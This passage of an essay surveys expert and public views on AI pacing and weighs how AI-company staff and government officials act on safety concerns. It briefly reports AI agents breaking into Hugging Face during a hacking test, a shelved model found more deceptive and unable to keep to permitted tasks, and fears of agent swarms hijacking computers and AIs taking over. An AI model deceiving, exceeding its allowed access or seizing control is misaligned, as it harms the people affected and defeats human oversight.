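### What AI researchers think

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and only about one in ten replied.

In a survey, Field asked when we should build AGI, defined as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The possible answers were "never", "eventually, but not soon", "soon, but not as fast as possible", and "as fast as possible". There was little agreement, even among people in the same kind of job. Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided.

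Their answers were linked to whether they saw AI as a tool that people can always control or as an agent that might develop goals of its own. Participants rated the claim that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4, and people who never wanted it averaged 1.8. This suggests that the accelerationist and cautious stances reflect real differences in belief. But Field linked two beliefs whenever their correlation was statistically significant and at least 0.25, so even weakly related beliefs could be linked, and people in each cluster still disagree about a lot.

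The survey also gives weaker evidence about safety researchers than about academics. The safety researchers' average scores, such as 1.57, 1.86 and 4.29, are all whole numbers divided by seven, so these averages probably cover only seven people. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that supported Field's work.

Field suggests that many sceptics haven't encountered the arguments. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41 percent of everyone else. The gap may exist because reading about safety makes people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about it. When Field gave the participants short passages to read, including some about catastrophic risk, their opinions barely changed, which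 slightly favours the second explanation.

Only 17 percent said that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time, though the labels would lead you to expect more disagreement. People in industry rejected the idea more firmly than the safety researchers did.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more doubtful than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth, perhaps because people who expect such growth are more eager to join the companies. A doomer or an accelerationist could hold either of the interviewees' two most common worries, which were that power would become concentrated and that progress would speed up out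 of public view.

By November 2026, it had become harder to dismiss researchers' unease as the opinion of a few campaigners. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier models. But the figure combines people who want slower development with people who want it to stop, and the two groups would vote differently on most proposals.

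These disagreements are mostly about what AI will do. *Why They Disagree* (2025) examines opposing experts' arguments about extinction and jobs, and finds that they disagree about causes and forecasts rather than about which outcomes would be good. In one example, involving the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, the experts disagree about whether people can control advanced AI and recover from its failures. The disagreement with researchers who would gladly let machines take over the world is an exception, because no forecast could settle whether humans should stay in charge.

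### What the public thinks

Few members of the public are accelerationists. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll of American adults in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right, and 8 percent too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. About half considered it highly important for the government to promote innovation.

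That doesn't make 64 percent of Americans doomers. Ortutay and Sanders spoke to a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. He might welcome an AI that designed new drugs. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a September 2026 poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about its scientific benefits. Many ordinary people therefore seem to want something like pacing, though hardly any would use the word.

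### Five questions

One scale from slow to fast can't distinguish the truck driver from Yudkowsky. It is more informative to ask people five questions:

1. How fast should AI advance?
2. Which technologies should advance first?
3. On what conditions?
4. Who decides?
5. Who has to prove what before development goes ahead or stops?

The other four questions are useful only if people who agree about speed disagree on some of them. The table shows how six people from earlier sections would answer, judging by what they have written. None of them answered these exact questions, so some entries are inferences, especially in the last column.

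| Person | How fast? | Which technologies? | On what conditions? | Who decides? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillaume Verdon | As fast as possible | Whatever the market finds useful | None | Buyers, sellers and investors | Critics, that a restriction is worth having |
| Matthew Barnett | Faster than now | General-purpose AI | Would wait only for a large enough cut in risk | Developers, without governments forcing them to wait | Supporters of a delay, that it would cut the risk enough |
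| Vitalik Buterin | Fast for defences, with an emergency brake on computing power | Defensive and decentralised ones | Liability for harm, and the brake if that is too weak | As many people as possible, but three international bodies for the brake | Victims, in court, that an AI harmed them |
| Dario Amodei | More slowly than now, but still fast | AI in general, with frontier models held back | Safety work keeps up | AI companies together, and governments | Developers, that they can manage the risks |
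| Chinasa Okolo | No particular speed | AI that serves the public interest | Fairness, sustainability and public values | The public, through democratic institutions | Developers, that they are serving the public |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Stop, for the most capable AI | Nuclear energy, medicine and ways to make humans more intelligent | A treaty with monitored chips and no end date | An international agency | Developers, that a large training run is safe |

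Verdon's label fits him well, apart from his support for work on making AI reliable. Barnett is an effective altruist, part of the movement e/acc's name mocks, yet he and Verdon hold similar views on how fast AI should be developed. But Barnett would accept a delay if it made AI safe enough to be worth the wait, and Verdon's thermodynamic argument doesn't include that exception.

Okolo is the hardest to place on a single scale. A pollster might count her as cautious because she opposes accelerationism, but she objects to who controls AI and who benefits from it. She could support building a public system quickly and still oppose a private one at any speed.

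Yudkowsky is the person most likely to be called a decel, and the word accurately describes his views on superintelligence. But he would probably side with Andreessen against most regulators on nuclear power or risky medical trials.

Buterin and Amodei might both choose Field's answer "soon, but not as fast as possible", but they disagree about power. Buterin fears any organisation that gets far ahead of the rest. Amadori and colleagues quote an essay in which Amodei hopes democracies can turn their superiority in AI into a "durable advantage". Of the two, only Buterin has "acc" in his label, although he is also the one who proposed an emergency brake.

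Amodei partly fits two labels that ought to exclude each other, because he wants the whole AI industry to slow down and democracies to stay ahead while it does. Amadori and colleagues use his essays to illustrate the dominance doctrine, including his argument that American and allied companies must have better models than China's. By e/acc's standards, his September 2026 call for pacing makes him a decel.

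## Holding the position inside an AI company

Amodei wants AI companies to slow down, and he runs one of the leading ones. Many employees of these companies are in a similar position. In July 2026, 1,134 AI staff, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the American government to help develop ways of slowing AI research (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). An outsider could fairly ask why people who think AI is moving too fast keep building it.

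### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints time to work. But managers listen more closely to people who might leave, so someone too loyal to leave has little power.

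Hirschman began by asking why years of competition from lorries had not forced Nigeria's railway to improve its poor service. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, and the railway, which could fall back on public money, kept the customers who complained less. An AI company could lose its safety researchers in the same way. If the strongest objectors leave first, managers hear fewer objections afterwards.

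Hirschman also saw that people can't fully leave some organisations. Parents who move their child from a bad state school to a private one still live among the people the state school educates. Someone who resigns from an AI company still lives in a world with its models. If they fear that those models could kill everyone, resigning doesn't make them safer, so they have to ask whether they would have more influence inside or outside.

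*Tempered Radicalism and the Politics of Ambivalence and Change* (1995), by Debra Meyerson and Maureen Scully, describes "tempered radicals" who stay in their organisations. They are committed to their employer and also to a cause that conflicts with its culture, such as feminists in companies run by men. They often work through small wins and keep in touch with people outside who share the cause. Colleagues may think them disloyal, while fellow campaigners may think they have sold out. If they put off their demands until they have more power, they may no longer want the same things by the time they get it.

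A small win at an AI company might be persuading managers to run existing monitors during a hacking test. OpenAI didn't take this precaution before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Persuading managers there to take it would probably have done more good than resigning, even though nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

### The argument for staying

People who stay usually argue that someone will build advanced AI whether or not they help, that careful people can change how their company builds it, and that a careful company can change how its rivals behave. Amodei relies on all three arguments in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He thinks the risk of disaster depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, so he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds.

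For a single employee, it is nearly always true that someone else will build it. If you turn the job down, the company hires the next candidate, so your effect is the difference between the two of you. That reduces both the blame and the credit for joining. If the next candidate for a safety job would have raised the same alarms, you achieve little by taking it. But an engineer who is much better than the next candidate speeds up AI development, even if they argue for caution.

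The claim is shakier for a whole company. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a commenter defends Anthropic with rough numbers. If the chance of a good outcome is about 80 percent when Anthropic moves quickly but only 60 percent when a rival does, then stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. Suppose Anthropic has a 30 percent chance of getting there first. Competing then raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to 66 percent. But if one more strong competitor makes every company hurry, and hurrying lowers each one's chance of a good outcome by six points, the benefit disappears. Every company also has a motive to believe that it is the one with the 80 percent chance.

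Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) reports that Amodei left OpenAI because he wanted to build a more trusted model, and that he founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees. Amazon and Google later invested billions in it. Like OpenAI's founders, Amodei added a well-funded competitor to the race, and nobody can say with much confidence whether AI is safer as a result.

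Careful employees can change how a company builds AI, but someone who thinks the company shouldn't exist probably won't apply, and might not get through the interviews. So when most of a company's staff believe it is doing the right thing, that is partly because of who applies and gets hired.

They also have money at stake. Dave Karpf, who often analyzes technology executives' manifestos, writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that he keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Many employees also own shares. Anthropic's share price rose by $14.57 on the day Amodei announced the training delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). An employee with 10,000 shares gained $145,700 that day. Someone in that position can be sincere about safety and still put off a question whose answer might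 oblige them to leave.

Safety staff also lend the company their credibility. When a respected researcher writes the safety report for a new model, customers and governments trust the model more. If managers would have released the model whatever the report said, the researcher's work has mainly helped sell it. One useful test is whether safety staff have ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do.

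Amodei calls his argument about rivals the "Race to the Top". He says many recruits join Anthropic because it is known for some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Commercial pressure can sometimes have the same effect. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, notes that Anthropic's attention to safety has helped it win business customers. But customers reward only the care they can see. They notice when a model gives unreliable answers, but they can't tell whether its developer could stop a spy from stealing it.

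In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but worries that candidates may praise whatever practice they think will get them the job. His larger complaint is that a company leading the race to the top also leads the race to superintelligence. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and says that a company that is behind can still raise others' standards, though less powerfully. If good practices spread nearly as well from second place, a careful company could get most of the benefit without pushing the frontier. Anthropic's whole strategy depends on how much influence a company loses by being second, which nobody has measured.

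### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing down

Amodei had long preferred to invest in safety without asking anyone to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He still expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. So he feels the harm of delay, but he gives two reasons for accepting some delay.

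One of Amodei's reasons was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. He thought that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

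He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors can agree among themselves.
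3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei thinks the pause the Future of Life Institute wanted in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people significantly, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more about what can go wrong from current models. He believes that if a slowdown gave them even another year or two before models reached critical capability levels, they could greatly reduce the risk.

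He is probably right about the experiments. But the 2023 letter also called for shared safety rules and outside auditors, and people could have used a pause to set those up. Amodei partly answers this in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he argues that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers because nobody yet knew what form they would take. That worry is reasonable for detailed testing rules, but it applies much less to letting evaluators into the building, which would have been useful whatever the dangers turned out to be.

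### What Anthropic did in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards.

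*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused model launches and brought in embedded evaluators. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this result in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Most of the work continues during the delay because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods with the models they already have.

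The waiting period does more because it applies again to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also estimated its effect. These are the results if companies keep to the wait throughout AI's takeoff, the period when AI rapidly speeds up AI research:

| Wait before each new model can help with AI research | Delay until AI can do all AI research (Lifland) | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay until superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
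|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so an error in it would affect both sets of estimates, and their agreement is not independent confirmation. Even so, 126 days is only about a third of the shorter period Amodei hoped for. Lifland and his colleagues want an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

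The main purpose of the training delay may have been to improve security, which a count of days doesn't measure. To break even in the model from the section on delay, holding AI back by two or three days has to lower a 20 percent risk by only about 0.004 percentage points. If better security prevented even one theft of a dangerous model, the six-week delay would be well worth it. The delay is poor evidence that one company can slow frontier AI development, but it could still be a good precaution.

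Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A LessWrong reader asked whether it might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be using its chips for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could settle the question if Anthropic lets them publish the answer. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied by January. To hold him to that, an employee would need to know what result would leave him dissatisfied.

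The length of the wait also shows how much competition limits what one company will do alone. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. A company that waited 60 days alone would fall behind those that didn't wait at all, so Amodei's proposal is at least consistent with Anthropic's shorter wait. For the same reason, voluntary measures are unlikely to deliver the pace he thinks is safe.

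### Should a company set its own pace?

Karpf answered Amodei's September essay by objecting that AI companies shouldn't be pacing themselves. He believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", because he wasn't worried enough to delay taking Anthropic public. Anthropic went ahead in November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. It announced the training delay eleven days later.

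Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Karpf points out that banks let supervisors in because the government requires it. Evaluators at Anthropic would do work similar to that of its employees. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs there, and if Anthropic's investors pay them as much as employees earn, they will have the same interests as employees. He expects a relationship like the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the auditor that approved Enron's accounts before Enron collapsed.

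The evaluators' first results are more encouraging than that. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. ABC News reports that METR found the company improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding became public even though it was awkward for a company calling on everyone to slow down. But Anthropic had invited METR, and it could invite a different evaluator next time.

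Karpf goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei had already asked for binding rules modelled on aviation, with the power to block unsafe models, and in November he proposed making embedded evaluators compulsory. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports Amodei's warning that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

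Karpf also suspects that Amodei supports only the rules that help Anthropic, such as requiring tests it already performs. This pattern is hard to interpret, because a sincere company would also adopt the practices it believes in and then recommend them. Anthropic's response to rules that would burden it is better evidence. A compulsory 60-day wait would be such a rule, since it is more than four times as long as the company's current wait. If Congress took up the proposal and Anthropic lobbied for a shorter wait, Karpf would have a much stronger case.

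### OpenAI's shelved model and proposed limits

OpenAI faced a more direct test in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

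This is close to what conditional acceleration requires. OpenAI tested a finished model, didn't like the results, and gave up a release while its rivals went on selling theirs. The decision also suggests that safety staff at OpenAI can stop something the company wants to do. The sacrifice didn't last long, since GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Anthropic's delay came before its model existed. OpenAI had better evidence for its decision, but by then it also had a deceptive model on its computers, which staff could misuse or a thief could steal.

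On the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

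The limits need a measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives a one-in-ten chance to the word that comes next has a perplexity of 10, and if it improves to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would forbid companies from going below a set perplexity without approval.

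Four days later Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he thought perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. Kaplan expected a perplexity limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. This is a serious flaw in such a limit, because training by reward can cause alignment problems.

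OpenAI's proposal addresses how capable a model is, while Anthropic's 14-day waiting period addresses how soon a company can use it. A capability limit would be much stronger with a good way to measure capability. Until companies agree on a measure, such limits have no binding force, and the waiting period only slightly constrains one company.

### People who joined, stayed and resigned

OpenAI's best-known departures came in 2024. Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned in May and wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He then went to work for another AI company, Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April and refused to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI dropped the demand and let former employees keep their shares. Kokotajlo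 later founded the AI Futures Project, which now publishes estimates of how little the companies' delays achieve.

In 2025, people left and joined AI companies for similar reasons. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, announced his departure in January and said the pace of development terrified him. He thought that even a lab trying to develop AI responsibly would have to speed up if others cut corners. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that he was joining to work on Claude's character, even though he didn't think any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He and Adler would probably agree about most of the dangers, but they differed over where they could be useful.

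The employees' July statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), gathered 1,171 signatures. It says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support international work on tools for pacing AI research. Leo Gao of OpenAI added more bluntly that the world is in "a deadly race" and "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that safety work may not keep up with new models arriving every couple of weeks.

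Signing together made it harder for a company to single out any one employee, though the employees hardly needed that protection, since Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed. The signatories were addressing the government, and none of them had to say that their own employer had done anything wrong. Signing was a form of voice, in Hirschman's sense, that was highly visible and carried very little risk. The signatures did show that a great many people inside the companies want a way to slow down, which makes it harder for a politician to dismiss pacing as an outsider's idea.

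David Robinson criticised OpenAI directly, but only as he left after three and a half years there. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) describes him as the person behind the safety reports for twelve launches. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his complaint that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures". He added that the failures were growing as the systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

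*OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, gives a longer account of the essay. Robinson said he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing nuclear meltdowns, and that people were so busy rushing that they could seldom consider large changes. In one case, a monitor raised an alarm about a model in training, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours later. He concluded that the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies.

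That conclusion challenges the argument for staying, because Robinson had about as good a position for changing OpenAI as an employee could hope for. He led the drafting of its current rules for dangerous capabilities, and as recently as 10 September he was advertising for someone to join his team. His experience suggests that someone can write a company's safety rules without having much effect on its habits. Staying may still have been useful, since OpenAI's rules might have been worse without him.

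Readers are often cynical about these letters. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) reports a suggestion that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That would be a good rule, and it should also cover people who stay. Someone who resigns after becoming rich sacrifices less, but may be more believable because they no longer depend on the company for their pay.

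Paul Christiano has tried something in between. He once led alignment work at OpenAI, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety and security committee, which has the final say on safety decisions. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that by November Christiano was publicly calling for a pause and warning that AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. A director has more power to act on such a warning than an ordinary employee does. If the committee approves the next model anyway, people will reasonably ask what his membership has changed.

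### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees from losing their jobs if they report a danger they think their company is hiding. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass the law.

The law covers employees of frontier developers whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. A company can't punish them for reporting its activities if they have reasonable cause to believe those activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety through a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic under the law if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Employees can also report breaches of the law itself. They may go to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers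 must let these employees report anonymously inside the company and send monthly updates to anyone who does.

If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This demanding standard helps employees who couldn't otherwise prove what their managers were thinking.

An engineer who discovers a danger outside their own job may not qualify for protection under California's SB 53, and a contractor may not either. The law also doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper. Much of what worried Robinson would be hard to report under it, because a culture of sprinting isn't a specific danger. Other Californian laws protect employees more broadly when they report lawbreaking, but a company can be careless without breaking any law.

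In early October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted with three employees for handling sensitive information outside its procedures. The Wall Street Journal had reported that they were safety researchers. Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't be free to reveal whatever technical secrets they like, but said the kind of information mattered a great deal. The law would also treat a report to the attorney general about a catastrophic danger very differently from a leak of training methods to a competitor.

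### Deciding in advance when to object

Standards inside a company usually slip gradually, and people tend to compare this year with last year. If a company became 10 percent less careful each year after you joined, no single year would look alarming, but after five years it would be only 59 percent as careful. By then you would have friends there and probably more shares. It therefore helps to write down beforehand what would make you object and what would make you leave.

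These conditions need to be as definite as the ones for releasing a model. A researcher could write that they will object formally if managers shorten a planned safety test to meet a launch date, and resign if managers release a model that failed a safety test and give no reason the researcher could defend to an outsider. They could give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI and plan to review it together every six months. They could also save enough to live on for a year, since a threat to resign is more believable from someone who can afford to carry it out.

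Companies also have trouble keeping such promises. TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped the central pledge of its 2023 safety policy, which was not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Anthropic's leaders argued that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors carried on. They may be right, but an employee who had joined because of that pledge needed to decide whether it had been a condition of working there or only something they hoped the company would do. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anyone who works there could ask him what evidence would convince him, and write down the answer.

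A written condition can also turn out to be wrong. The test a model failed might have been badly designed, or the person leaving might be the only one who knows how to fix the problem. So it is better to treat a broken condition as a strong reason to leave that only a new argument can outweigh, and the inconvenience of resigning that month doesn't count as one. An employee who leaves without explaining why gives managers no reason to change, while telling them the conditions in advance gives them a chance to respond before anyone has to resign.

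## Holding the position inside a government or regulator

An official who thinks an AI company is careless may have the legal power to stop it, whereas an employee can object or leave. Governments therefore restrict what officials can own, say and decide. The restrictions differ between people hired to advance a political view and people hired to serve whichever government is in office.

### Appointees and career staff

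An American president fills about 4,000 political jobs with people who are supposed to advance the president's policies, and can dismiss most of them at will. A president elected after promising faster AI can properly appoint people who want faster AI. Career staff normally keep their jobs when a new president takes office, and they have to serve each president equally well. The Trump administration has moved to make tens of thousands of career staff in policy jobs easier to dismiss, which makes them less distinct from political appointees.

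Britain has a similar division. Its Civil Service Code requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. Impartiality means deciding each case on its merits and serving governments of different parties equally well. Special advisers, whom ministers hire for political help, are exempt from the objectivity and impartiality requirements.

Conflict-of-interest rules cover both kinds of official. Under American criminal law, officials can't work on a particular matter that would directly affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or young child, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies. A separate ethics rule applies for a year after an official leaves an employer. During that year, the official should stand aside from matters involving the employer if a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency decides that it needs them. Political, religious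 or moral views are not a reason to stand aside under this rule. So an official can work on AI policy while believing that AI will cure cancer or kill everyone, but a large holding of Nvidia shares would be a legal problem.

British civil servants must declare any shares or business interests that they could use their job to benefit, and follow any instructions about keeping or selling them. Senior officials may have to wait up to two years before taking certain jobs outside government.

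The two countries differ more over public advocacy. America's Hatch Act bars federal employees from party campaigning at work and from using their office to influence an election. They can still generally voice opinions about AI as private citizens, though an agency can discipline someone whose remarks disrupt its work. Britain forbids civil servants from any public activity that might appear to compromise their impartial service. A career official in its technology department would have taken a real risk by signing the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and much the same risk by adding "e/acc" to a profile.

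### Can someone with strong views regulate fairly?

In 1979, an American appeals court ruled that Michael Pertschuk, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, could stay on a proceeding to restrict television advertising aimed at children. Advertisers wanted him removed because he had spoken publicly against such advertising. The court held that officials writing a general rule should be removed only on clear and convincing evidence that they have an "unalterably closed mind". Courts are stricter when an agency is judging one company, because the official then has to find facts about that company fairly.

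An official who has called for slower AI can help write a rule about testing. But if that official declared a particular company's model unsafe before seeing the test results, someone else should decide that company's case. The same applies to an accelerationist who promised the company a quick approval.

The law sets only a minimum, and officials can meet it while leaning heavily towards the answer they want. Officials' conduct is better evidence of fairness than their opinions about AI. Fair officials apply the mandate they were given, disclose their interests, and state beforehand what evidence would change their decision.

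Applying a mandate can be uncomfortable for officials on both sides of the AI debate. Suppose a law requires an agency to block any model that gives substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. An accelerationist there has to block a model that gives such help, even if they believe the delay will lead to deaths, unless the law lets them take those deaths into account. A colleague who fears superintelligence has to approve a model that gives no such help, even if they wish nobody had built it. Either can argue for a different law or resign, but they can't quietly apply the law they would have preferred.

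Stating the evidence in advance is harder because officials like to keep their options open. In the invented case, the agency could decide before the tests that a model fails if novices who use it complete twice as many steps towards a weapon as novices who use a search engine. Officials who disagree about AI in general could then reach the same decision from the same result.

It also makes sense to want some impatient people in a regulator, because even officials with no opinion about AI have a motive to wait. Journalists can find the victims of a dangerous product and name the official who approved it, but hardly anyone notices the victims of a delay. Hoping for a well-paid job in the industry gives officials a motive to approve products, which is why the rules on later employment matter.

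### Two officials who feared the race

Ian Hogarth, a British technology investor, published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI". He wanted governments to control access to the most powerful computing hardware. He also admitted that he was part of the race, since he had invested in more than fifty AI start-ups, including Anthropic.

Two months later the British government made him chair of its new AI taskforce, which had an initial £100 million. The government announced that he had agreed to sell relevant personal holdings in companies that build large AI models. This dealt with a more serious conflict than his opinion, which was public and which anyone could allow for. A stake in Anthropic would have given him a reason to favour one of the companies he was testing.

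Hogarth didn't slow the race while in office, and his job gave him no power to. The taskforce hired researchers and tested models with companies' voluntary cooperation. His first progress report, in September 2023, was mostly about moving quickly. He wrote that the department had employed just one specialist in frontier AI when he arrived. He stayed on as chair when the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, and when ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, he said that security had been its focus from the start. That was a diplomatic description of a change of emphasis, though the institute kept testing for serious dangers. Someone can reasonably want AI companies to go more slowly and the government to learn faster, but Hogarth's mandate covered only helping the government learn.

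Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute caused more trouble. He had helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback, and in 2023 he said on a podcast that he saw a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people died. In March 2024, before the institute had announced his appointment, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the institute's parent agency were threatening to resign because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, and any resignations over the appointment were not made public.

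The commerce secretary appointed Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, covering skills such as biology, hacking and programming. The reports described what the models could do and left release decisions to the companies. Nothing in them suggested that Christiano had used the institute to hold AI back, though outsiders couldn't see what he advised in private. People who objected to his appointment were right that a testing body needs to look neutral. But they objected to his beliefs and associations, which the ethics rules don't cover, and his published work is better evidence of how he did the job.

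After leaving government he became much more outspoken, and by November 2026 he was calling for a pause. He may have kept to a narrow mandate in office and said what he thought afterwards. That explanation fits at least as well as the one a sceptic might give, that he had been biased all along.

### Two officials who wanted speed

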